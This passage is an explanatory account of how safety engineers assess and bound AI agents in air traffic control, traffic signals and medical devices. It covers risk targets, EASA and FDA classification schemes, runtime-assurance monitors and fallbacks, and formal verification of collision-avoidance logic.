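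The collision led the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, to change its procedures in 2003 so that crews follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written by a pilot, notes that pilots trained in the United States already did this. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its advice when one aircraft is not following it, and European rules required airlines to install this version on existing aircraft by December 2015.

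The heading agent needs a matching requirement to withdraw its proposals for any aircraft following TCAS advice. The agent could rely on the crew to report the advice by radio, but that report may come too late. At Überlingen, the 757's crew reported the advice 23 seconds after TCAS first told them to descend, and only 13 seconds before the collision. A direct data link from TCAS to the agent would be faster, but it would add another component for the engineers to analyse.

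### Simulating pilots, controllers and systems together

STPA can identify a dangerous combination, but the developers also need to know how often it would cause an accident. They usually estimate this with an event tree, which starts with an incident and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

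Suppose an aircraft is accelerating for take-off when another taxis onto the runway by mistake, and the controller notices and radios a warning in 90% of such cases. A warning helps only if the crew can still stop, so if half the warnings come too late, the safeguard works 45% of the time, even though an event tree would count every warning as a success for the controller. The safeguard's value also depends on the other safeguards. In clear weather the pilots may usually see the other aircraft first, so the warning changes little, but in fog it may be their only way to learn of the danger in time.

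Henk Blom, Sybert Stroeve and colleagues in the Netherlands model these interactions directly. In their simulations, each pilot, controller and technical system is an agent with its own reaction times and its own, possibly wrong, information about the situation. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the scenario many times, with new random values for the uncertain quantities, and counts the collisions.

If one simulation run in ten million ends in a collision, researchers would need about a billion runs to see 100 collisions and estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. Rare-event methods reduce this work by splitting the path to a collision into stages. Researchers use one set of runs to estimate how often the aircraft get fairly close, then start the next set from those cases to estimate how often they get closer still. If there are seven stages, each with a probability of one in ten, multiplying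 them gives one in ten million, and each stage might need only a few thousand runs.

In *Contrasting Safety Assessments of a Runway Incursion Scenario* (2013), Stroeve, Blom and Bakker assessed the same runway scenario with an event tree and with an agent-based simulation. The two methods differed considerably on how the performance of people and technical systems affected accident risk. In the simulation, the risk depended on how the people and systems interacted, so it could not be inferred from how well each performed individually. A developer who used only the event tree could therefore spend money improving the wrong safeguard.

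The simulation is only as good as its assumptions about human behaviour, and there are too few real collisions to check its results directly. The method has also been little tested on AI. Stroeve and colleagues applied their 2026 framework to an AI assistant that helps controllers sequence aircraft, but their conclusions are qualitative because such systems are still in research and development. The framework excludes generative AI and systems that keep adapting.

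### Severity classes and numerical targets

Once the engineers know the hazards, they rate each one by its worst credible effect. Certification rules for large aeroplanes attach a maximum probability to each class:

| Class | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
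| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from dividing an overall accident rate among possible failures. When regulators developed these rules, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. If an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 67 years to accumulate a billion hours, so testing alone cannot show that a new system meets the target.

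Engineers do not normally calculate such a probability for software. EASA explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random. For software, the severity class determines the required rigour, which aviation calls the assurance level. For learned components, however, EASA wants a cautious estimate of how often the component will fail, based on measured performance, when the assessment needs numbers. It acknowledges that linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

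For now, EASA keeps learned components out of the most critical roles. Under its 2024 concept paper, it will initially accept models trained on labelled examples only below the top two assurance levels for airborne equipment, which normally correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. Similar limits apply to air traffic systems. The highest level allowed is lower for models that find patterns in unlabelled data, and the paper does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

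A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and agents that reason from explicit knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog summary, another proposed change would let developers apply for an assurance level one step lower if their system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

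The heading agent runs on the ground, where safety targets are set differently. European air traffic service providers set their own safety criteria and must allow for uncertainty when comparing their estimates with those criteria. An older rule from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, set a maximum of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours, counting only accidents to which air traffic management directly contributed.

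To turn such a figure into a target for the agent, suppose a provider allots it 1% of that total, or 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per flight hour. The agent makes two proposals per flight hour. Controllers catch 99% of the dangerous ones, and one in 1,000 of those they miss leads to a collision. The largest acceptable share of dangerous proposals is then:

1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ (2 × 0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻⁶

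That is about one proposal in 130,000. If controllers catch only 90%, the limit is ten times stricter, at about one dangerous proposal in 1.3 million. The software's target therefore depends heavily on how carefully people check its proposals, and their care may change once they have seen thousands of good ones.

### Risk and benefit in medicine

Medical device makers have no standard numerical target like aviation's one in a billion. They follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which also assesses risk by combining probability with severity. Manufacturers decide in advance what risk they will accept. They first try to design risks out, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. If a risk still exceeds the limit and reducing it further isn't practical, they can examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it.

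Manufacturers often split the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then causes harm. Suppose an agent that suggests insulin doses proposes a dangerously high dose once in every 1,000 suggestions, and one in 50 of those leads to a severe drop in blood sugar. The probability of harm is then one in 50,000 per suggestion. If doctors and patients working without the agent cause the same harm once in 10,000 doses, the agent makes patients safer, even though its failure rate would be far too high for a critical aircraft system.

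The comparison makes sense because patients are already ill and withholding treatment can also harm them, whereas airline passengers are already very safe. EASA's proposed credit for safety benefits would bring aviation slightly closer to medicine's approach.

Weighing benefit against risk is difficult when the people who benefit are not the ones who are harmed. A triage agent might save thousands of people an unnecessary trip to hospital but send home a few who are having heart attacks. The standard doesn't specify how to weigh one group's benefit against the other's harm. Manufacturers also set their own criteria, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

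### EASA's levels of AI

Severity classes take no account of how much an agent decides for itself. A controller can reject a dangerous heading from an agent that only makes proposals, but may have no time to intervene if the agent sends it directly to the aircraft. EASA therefore classifies AI systems by the authority that people keep over them:

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person using it |
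|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions | No direct interaction |
| 1A | Supports a person in gathering or analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a person in choosing what to do | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under a person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions, and a person steps in when alerted | Limited |
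| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions with nobody involved | None |

EASA's examples help distinguish the levels. An automatic landing that the pilot can abort at any moment is Level 2A, a virtual co-pilot that renegotiates tasks with the human pilot in ordinary language is Level 2B, and a fleet of drones whose operator intervenes only after an alert is Level 3A. The 2024 concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2, and the proposed third issue extends the guidance to Level 3.

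A system is classified at the highest level that any of its functions can reach, even if it spends most of its time doing something simpler. When in doubt, applicants choose the higher level. The heading agent is 1B, since the controller makes the decision and gives the instruction. If the developers added a button that sent the accepted heading to the cockpit, the agent would probably become 2A, although the controller would still make the same decision.

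EASA uses both the level and the severity class to decide how much evidence to require, so a Level 1B agent that could contribute to a collision still faces strict demands.

### The FDA's two-axis grid

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, puts the two considerations on a single chart. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations about evidence, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out these ideas. The comment period closed on 19 October. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away, noting that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only several years later.

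The grid's horizontal axis classifies software by what it does. At one end, the software gives information that does not direct anyone, such as a heart-risk score. Further along, it gives information that directs action, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts autonomously. The vertical axis rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics lists some of the FDA's placements on the grid. Software that suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Software that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department, or a patient how to adjust a daily insulin dose, ranks high even though it only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

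Developers could not lower a function's position by rewording its output. Hall Render explains that the FDA treats an output as more directive the more specific and personal it is. An output can direct action without the word "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA is also considering harm from excessive caution. A triage agent that sends everybody to hospital would never miss a heart attack, but it would cause unnecessary treatment and anxiety, and patients would eventually stop believing it.

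Neither scheme covers all three of the running cases, but applying both by analogy brings out their differences:

| Agent | EASA level | FDA activity | FDA consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes headings to a controller, who decides | 1B | Directs action | Severe |
| Sets green times at road junctions; an operator steps in when alerted | 3A | Between supervised and autonomous action | Limited to severe, depending on whether separate hardware blocks conflicting green lights |
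| Tells patients whether to go to an emergency department | 1B | Directs action | Severe |

Both schemes give the heading agent and the triage agent the same classification, although the controller has years of training and a radar screen, while the patient may have no way to check the answer. For this reason, the FDA is considering moving functions for patients higher on the consequences axis. EASA's level would stay the same, and only the separate description of the users would show the difference.

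Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, with consequences standing for severity and autonomy for probability, because less oversight makes it more likely that a wrong output causes harm. That holds if everything else is equal, but neither axis measures how often the agent makes mistakes. If a supervised agent is wrong once in 20 cases and clinicians catch 80% of its errors, one case in 100 goes wrong. An autonomous agent that is wrong once in 1,000 cases would be ten times safer, but the grid would still rank it as riskier.

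Covington identifies three other gaps. The paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices, so a developer may not know whether the grid applies. It does not specify the level of scrutiny for each region of the grid. It also does not explain how the grid relates to the FDA's three existing device risk classes, which affect the route to approval a manufacturer must take.

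Agents that perform several tasks are especially hard to place on the grid. A hospital agent might look up a blood result, suggest a dose change and then enter the order, and each step belongs at a different point. EASA would assign the whole system the highest level reached by any of its functions. The FDA has no such rule and is asking for advice on how chains of actions, tool use and human oversight should affect its requirements.

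## Limiting what the agent can do with monitors and fixed rules

If the heading agent is trained, its developers will find it very hard to show that it meets its target of no more than about one dangerous proposal in 130,000. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by leaving the agent unverified and surrounding it with simpler parts that they can verify. Those parts must keep the system safe whatever the agent does.

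### Using a simple program to control a complex one

Sha uses list sorting to explain the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program always works, but can prove nothing about a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a small verified component that stops it from adding, changing or deleting items. A single pass through the result shows whether it is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final answer is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

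Flying an aircraft is harder because there is often no quick way to check that a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if it isn't the best one. This design is called the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems while they run.

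Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. It has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the much older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### The runtime-assurance loop

Engineers now call the general method runtime assurance. A runtime monitor watches the agent, and a fallback takes over when the monitor finds a problem. In a typical version, the system repeats four steps, often many times a second:

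1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to and checks whether the fallback could keep the system safe from there.
3. If it could, a switch passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the fallback.
4. The fallback moves the system away from danger, and the switch returns control to the agent once a set condition holds.

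The system starts in a state from which the fallback works, and the monitor accepts only actions that lead to another such state. The fallback is therefore still available when the monitor rejects an action. This proof does not depend on the agent, so developers can replace the agent without repeating it. It does depend on the monitor's model of the aircraft being accurate. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the guarantee fails if the real system differs significantly from the model. Designers can allow for limited errors, such as gusts up to a given strength, by checking every state that those errors could produce.

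The monitor has to look ahead because a system can be doomed before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no action can save it. A car at distance *d* that can brake at rate *a* can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies:

v² ≤ 2ad

If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it can safely travel at up to 40 metres per second when it is 100 metres from the wall, but only 20 when it is 25 metres away. The monitor can check this formula almost instantly. For more complicated systems, engineers may be unable to find a formula, so the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state instead. The further ahead it simulates, the less accurate the prediction becomes.

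The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in use on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014, works this way, with a human pilot in place of the agent. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

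Designers also have to decide when the agent gets control back. If the agent regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may immediately repeat its mistake, and control can switch rapidly back and forth. This "chattering" wears out moving parts. Designers can instead keep the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person approving the return. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

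Another option is to replace the abrupt switch with a gradual one. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. The system was tested on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and location, and the system prevented every violation. However, the flights tested a human pilot's commands, and an AI pilot might produce sequences of commands that no human would try.

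Developers can also reduce what the monitor has to check by giving the agent fewer choices. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, which chooses among predefined lanes and flight levels instead of arbitrary headings. As it plans, it draws on a library of strategies informed by experts and checks for conflicts using a simulation of the airspace that includes uncertainty. Because the list of possible actions is short, engineers can examine each type in advance. However, Mallard only suits airspace organised into such routes.

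### The ASTM standard for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets requirements for this design. ASTM wrote it for drones but says it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. The standard uses "complex function" to mean anything that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, including a trained agent. Besides the monitor, switch and fallback, it requires an input manager, which checks incoming data before the other trusted parts use it.

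The standard sets two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe operation, and the inner one triggers the fallback early enough to stop the system from reaching the outer one. Four things can then happen:

- The system stays within the inner limit and the agent keeps control.
- The system crosses the inner limit, the fallback brings it back, and the agent resumes.
- The fallback cannot bring it back inside the inner limit, but keeps flying it safely.
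- The system crosses the outer limit, which means that runtime assurance has failed.

Developers must also work out where the protection applies. It covers only conditions in which both a monitor can detect trouble and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If a drone's monitor works in winds up to 40 knots but its automatic landing works only up to 25, the agent may fly only in winds up to 25 knots, however well it performs in stronger ones.

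Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted parts need the assurance level that the agent's job would otherwise have required. If a wrong action by the agent could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and fallback must meet the strictest standard. The work is still easier because those parts are simpler and developers can improve the agent later without recertifying as much of the system.

ASTM warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed agent. Suppose the fallback fails once in 10,000 activations. With the same monitor and fallback, the system will fail about once in ten million hours if the agent triggers the fallback once every 1,000 hours, but about once in 10,000 hours if the agent triggers it every hour.

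### Two aircraft flying head-on

The standard requires developers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Air traffic control shows why this matters. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, 40 nautical miles apart, and flying straight at each other at 480 knots each. They must stay 5 miles apart. Their closing speed is 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute, so they cover the 35 miles between them and a loss of separation in:

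35 ÷ 960 × 3,600 ≈ 131 seconds

These aircraft are already too close for the heading agent, which only handles conflicts at least four minutes away. It may have proposed a bad heading earlier, or none at all. The fallback is now an alarm from a separate monitor and a controller who responds to it. ASTM allows a person to fill this role.

The controller has much less than 131 seconds, because an aircraft that turns just before separation is lost will still come too close. If one aircraft turns by an angle θ when the two are *D* miles apart, and they keep the same speed, the closest they will come is D × sin(θ/2). For a 30-degree turn to keep them 5 miles apart, *D* must be at least 5 ÷ sin 15°, or 19.3 miles. They reach that distance after only 78 seconds, and several delays come out of that time:

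| Delay (illustrative figures) | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The radar updates and the monitor raises the alarm | 10 |
| The controller understands the problem and picks a heading | 15 |
| The controller gives the instruction and the pilot repeats it | 10 |
| The pilot begins the turn | 10 |
| The aircraft turns gradually, at about one degree per second | 14 |
| **Total** | **59** |

The last figure is about half the duration of the turn, because the aircraft is already moving sideways while it turns. That leaves 19 seconds, which a single misheard instruction could use up. To allow for all the delays, the monitor has to detect the conflict when the aircraft are at least 35 miles apart.

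The deadline would be later if the fallback were a descent instead of a turn. Controllers can also separate aircraft by 1,000 feet of height, and an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute takes about 30 seconds to descend that far. The pilot could begin the descent as late as 101 seconds after the start, compared with about 63 for the turn. But the descent works only if no other aircraft is below, so the monitor would have to check that as well.

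### Traffic signals with three layers of control

Traffic signals have used a layered design for decades. In Pittsburgh, the top layer is a Surtrac agent at each junction, which decides which direction gets a green light and for how long. Below it, a conventional signal controller applies fixed rules. If Surtrac sends a command to end a green light after two seconds, the controller keeps the light green for the minimum time. The controller also adds the yellow light and a short period when every direction has red, so that cars already in the junction can leave.

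The bottom layer is a conflict monitor, a separate device that measures the voltages going to the lights. It holds a table of which signals may be green together. If two conflicting greens stay on for about half a second, it disconnects the controller and makes the lights flash, usually until a technician resets the device. Because it measures the voltages at the lights, it can also detect wiring faults that the agent and the controller cannot. It needs no information about traffic, so engineers can replace Surtrac with a different agent without changing the monitor.

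This protection allowed the Carnegie Mellon researchers to test Surtrac on public roads without proving that its plans were always safe. In the 2012 trial at nine junctions, they reported that journeys took about 25% less time and vehicles spent about 40% less time waiting than under the previous signal timings. The city later expanded the system to about 50 junctions, and the traffic technology company Miovision bought the researchers' spin-off in 2022. The trial figures are old, and they measure efficiency rather than collisions.

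The conflict monitor also checks only for conflicting green lights, so it does nothing when agents at neighbouring junctions fill the road between them with cars. Engineers would need a sensor to detect the queue and a rule that holds back further cars. More generally, a monitor can detect a violation only if it has access to the relevant information (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026).

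### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed dosing rule

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the FDA (2025) clearance documents, its software has a conversation service, which the company calls the UpDoc Agent, and a separate clinical service. Patients can tell the agent by voice or text about their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and the insulin they have taken. The software then calculates the next dose from a plan their clinician set up.

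The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, a single adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, UpDoc locks and tells them to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a review by the clinician.

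In Simplex, the agent proposes an action and the monitor may reject it. UpDoc is stricter because its conversational agent does not choose the dose. That makes the dose calculation much easier to verify, since the same inputs always give the same result.

The FDA's summary does not use the term "language model", but the company does. The law firm Steptoe quotes the company's description of UpDoc as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, leaves open whether the company's June 2026 announcement of this referred to the device cleared in December or to a newer one. The FDA's public documents do not name a model.

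The evidence for clearance came from software verification, cybersecurity testing and human-factors studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. The company did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* accepts this evidence and finds UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin dose calculator. It also requires that future changes made under an approved plan keep the dosing logic deterministic.

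Skipping a clinical study is easier to defend for UpDoc's dosing rule than for its conversation with patients. The rule resembles d-Nav's, and the clinician controls it. But d-Nav's patients typed their readings on a keypad, while UpDoc's agent has to understand spoken readings, and the FDA's summaries give no figure for how often it misunderstands them.

Earlier clinical evidence supports the general approach. Between 2021 and 2022, Stanford researchers ran a randomised trial of a voice assistant that guided patients through insulin adjustments. Half of the 32 participants used it and the others received standard care. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than eight weeks, the length of the study, with standard care. But the trial was small and tested an earlier system, so it provides little evidence of how reliably a language model records what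 patients tell it.

Such errors matter because a correct rule gives a wrong dose when it receives wrong data. Suppose a patient takes 20 units, and the plan adds 10% when blood sugar is above 130 and subtracts 10% when it is below 80. The patient says "68", but the agent records 168. The software raises the dose to 22 units instead of cutting it to 18, and the 20% limit does not prevent this. If similar errors led to five increases of 20% in a row, the dose would reach about 50 units unless the clinician's maximum stopped it.

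For this reason, Innolitics thinks the greatest risk from the language model is that it extracts the wrong facts, not that it invents a dose. UpDoc can avoid this problem for blood sugar by taking readings directly from a connected glucose meter, but symptoms are harder to capture. If a patient mentions feeling "a bit wobbly" and the agent doesn't record it as a symptom, it won't trigger the software's lock.

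### When a monitor or fallback is not enough

A monitor needs its own reliable source of information. If the heading agent and its monitor use the same faulty radar feed, the monitor may approve a dangerous heading because both have the wrong position for the aircraft. A second copy of the agent would also be a poor monitor, because it would share the agent's faults. A monitor cannot safely rely on the agent's confidence estimates either. *GURU* (2026) notes that these estimates get worse when the data changes, which is when the check matters most.

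There must also be a safe state to switch to. A car can often stop, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest fallbacks such as circling in a clear area. Circling is harder to arrange if an agent managing a busy sector fails, because every aircraft then needs its own space and enough fuel to wait. Controllers may also have to take over more traffic than they can normally handle. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it comes down away from populated places, but this fallback would be unacceptable for an airliner. In a hospital, switching off an agent that controls a ventilator is safe only if something else keeps the patient breathing.

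False alarms cause harm too. If the heading agent meets its target of one dangerous proposal in 130,000, and its monitor wrongly rejects one safe proposal in 1,000, the monitor would raise about 130 false alarms for every dangerous proposal. Controllers who see that many would probably start ignoring its alarms. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but could miss more real conflicts.

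Because of this problem, the developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out when an automatic recovery would feel justified, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin a recovery. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident.

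When a system has several monitors, one fallback may create the danger that another is meant to prevent. For example, an aircraft might have to climb to avoid a hill but descend to avoid another aircraft. ASTM requires the system to have a rule for choosing between fallbacks and to obey only one source of commands at a time. The Tu-154's crew at Überlingen had more than one source. A fixed order of priority is easy to check, but it can break one limit to respect another. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that respects both, but its software is more complicated and harder to verify.

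Each added part can also fail or give attackers another way in. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller could do the whole job, or when engineers can verify the agent exhaustively.

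## Proving properties of an agent's decisions

A runtime monitor catches a bad action after the agent has proposed it. For some agents, developers can also prove in advance that the agent will never propose certain bad actions. They do this with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. The model might be the agent's own program, a set of equations for how aircraft move, or the parameters of a neural network.

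### A three-state example

Suppose an agent drives an unmanned aircraft around an airport. The aircraft is always parked, taxiing or stopped, and it either has the controller's clearance to taxi or doesn't, which makes six combinations. The property to prove is that the aircraft never taxis without clearance, so one of the six is forbidden.

Engineers can check this by model checking. A program starts from the first combination, parked without clearance, and follows every possible next step until it finds nothing new. In the developers' first version, the agent starts to taxi when it has clearance and stops when it reaches the runway. The checker soon finds a way to break the rule: the controller gives clearance, the aircraft starts to taxi, and the controller withdraws the clearance. The agent has no rule for this, so it keeps going. The checker reports the sequence of steps, called a counterexample,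 and the developers add a rule that stops the aircraft. The agent can then reach five combinations:

| Combination | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Parked, no clearance | The controller gives clearance |
| Parked, clearance | The controller withdraws it, or the aircraft starts to taxi |
| Taxiing, clearance | The controller withdraws it and the aircraft stops, or the aircraft reaches the runway, where its clearance ends and it stops |
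| Stopped, no clearance | The controller gives clearance |
| Stopped, clearance | The controller withdraws it, or the aircraft starts to taxi again |

No step leads to taxiing without clearance, so the property holds however long the agent runs and whatever order the events come in. But in the model, the aircraft stops the instant it loses clearance, while a real one rolls on for several seconds. The model also assumes that the agent knows whether it has clearance, although a real agent could wrongly treat a message meant for another aircraft as its own.

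Engineers can add such details, but each one multiplies the number of combinations to check, as does each extra agent. Ten of these aircraft have about 60 million combinations, and twenty have almost four quadrillion.

### Checking beliefs, goals and plans

Belief-desire-intention agents suit model checking because their choices come from explicit plans. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) checked one such agent against the UK's Rules of the Air. Regulators normally certify an aircraft and license its pilot separately. If an agent replaces the pilot, the manufacturer has to show that the agent makes the decisions a pilot should, which includes following the rules.

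The researchers chose three rules. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on, make all its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not taxi without permission. In the logic they used, the first rule becomes:

□ (B(object approaching) ⇒ B(direction is right))

□ means "at every moment from now on" and B means "the agent believes". The first two rules conflict when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome, so the agent prioritises avoiding a collision over navigation.

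The researchers built two versions of the agent. Checking each rule took milliseconds for the simple version and minutes or hours for the fuller one, which had 44 plans written in a language designed for such agents. For the fuller version, the checker ran the agent's actual program, so the researchers did not have to show that a simplified description matched the code. The agent satisfied all three rules. When the researchers deliberately removed the priority, the agent turned right to avoid the other aircraft and then left again to navigate, and the checker detected the mistake.

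They also improved the agent by having it account for which way the other aircraft seemed to be turning. If the other pilot is already turning left, turning right makes a collision more likely, so the new agent turns left too. This broke the first rule as written, so the researchers had to change the property to match what a sensible pilot would do. Such judgements are hard to write down for a whole rulebook. The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) considers it impractical to formalise them all, because some passages have more than one interpretation.

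*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 23 properties, 15 of which came from interviews with experts about good airmanship. Model checking showed that one property was false for a version of the agent, and the researchers traced the error, corrected it and checked again. They also proved that the agent keeps at least 500 feet from another aircraft, which required a more detailed model because the original contained no distances.

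In the original model, the sensors can report anything at any time. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) explain in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that this lets the checker try every combination of inputs the agent could receive, so nobody has to model the world that produces them. The proof shows that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. If a sensor misses an aircraft, the agent can turn into it without violating the property. Dennis and colleagues leave sensors and flight controls to separate analysis, and argue that this keeps the assumptions about the real world explicit instead of hiding them in a complicated model.

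### ACAS X and the limits of safe advice

ACAS X, which the FAA developed to succeed TCAS, also advises pilots to climb or descend. Its designers had a computer score each possible piece of advice in a vast number of situations, rather than writing rules for when to give it. The scores, which are stored in a table, balance the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), verifying the system directly would mean considering at least half a trillion cases.

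*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) therefore starts with the advice instead of the table. It identifies the situations in which each piece of advice is safe if the pilot follows it, meaning the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

Suppose a pilot in level flight gets advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The model assumes that she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. If she reacts at once, she climbs 39 feet in the roughly three seconds it takes to reach the advised rate, and then at least 25 feet every second. Every path that complies with the advice is at or above this one. If the other aircraft is flying level at the same height and will come within 500 feet horizontally in six seconds, the advice is safe, because by then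 she will have climbed at least 111 feet. In five seconds, she might climb only 86 feet.

The researchers proved a general version of this argument with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. This version covers other speeds, heights and kinds of advice, and pilots who take several seconds to react. They then compared the result with the advice in a development version of ACAS X at all 648 billion points in its table.

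With an assumed reaction time of three seconds, the table's advice was not provably safe at about 15 billion points (2.3%) where some other advice was. The other 97.7% includes points where no advice was provably safe, so it is not a safety rate.

In one of the unsafe cases, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 50 feet per second, and the other is 1,200 feet above it and descending at the same rate. If both kept going this way, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart horizontally, and would be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they passed. But ACAS X tells the pilot not to climb. She levels off 155 feet above her starting height, and the aircraft pass with a vertical separation of only 67 feet. The researchers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal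 timing in the table, and the developers began to improve them.

Many of the 15 billion cases were less serious than they appeared, because the proof assumed that a pilot follows the same advice forever, while the real system can change its advice every second. A second paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), allowed for one later correction. This left between about 32 million and 900 million cases, depending on the assumed pilot response. In these, the table's first advice might leave no way to recover, even though a provably safe sequence of advice existed. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

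Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification of it. In flight, ACAS X estimates scores for situations that fall between the table's points, and they did not check those estimates. The proof also assumes exact sensors and two aircraft that never turn, one of which keeps a constant vertical speed. The 2021 paper relaxed some of these assumptions by letting both pilots make their own decisions.

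Proofs of this kind take a lot of work. Model checkers run automatically (*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, 2020), but the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). That paper's method derives the formulas for the safe situations automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) also reduces the work, by carrying the safety proof over to a rewritten version of the model.

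### The neural networks for ACAS Xu

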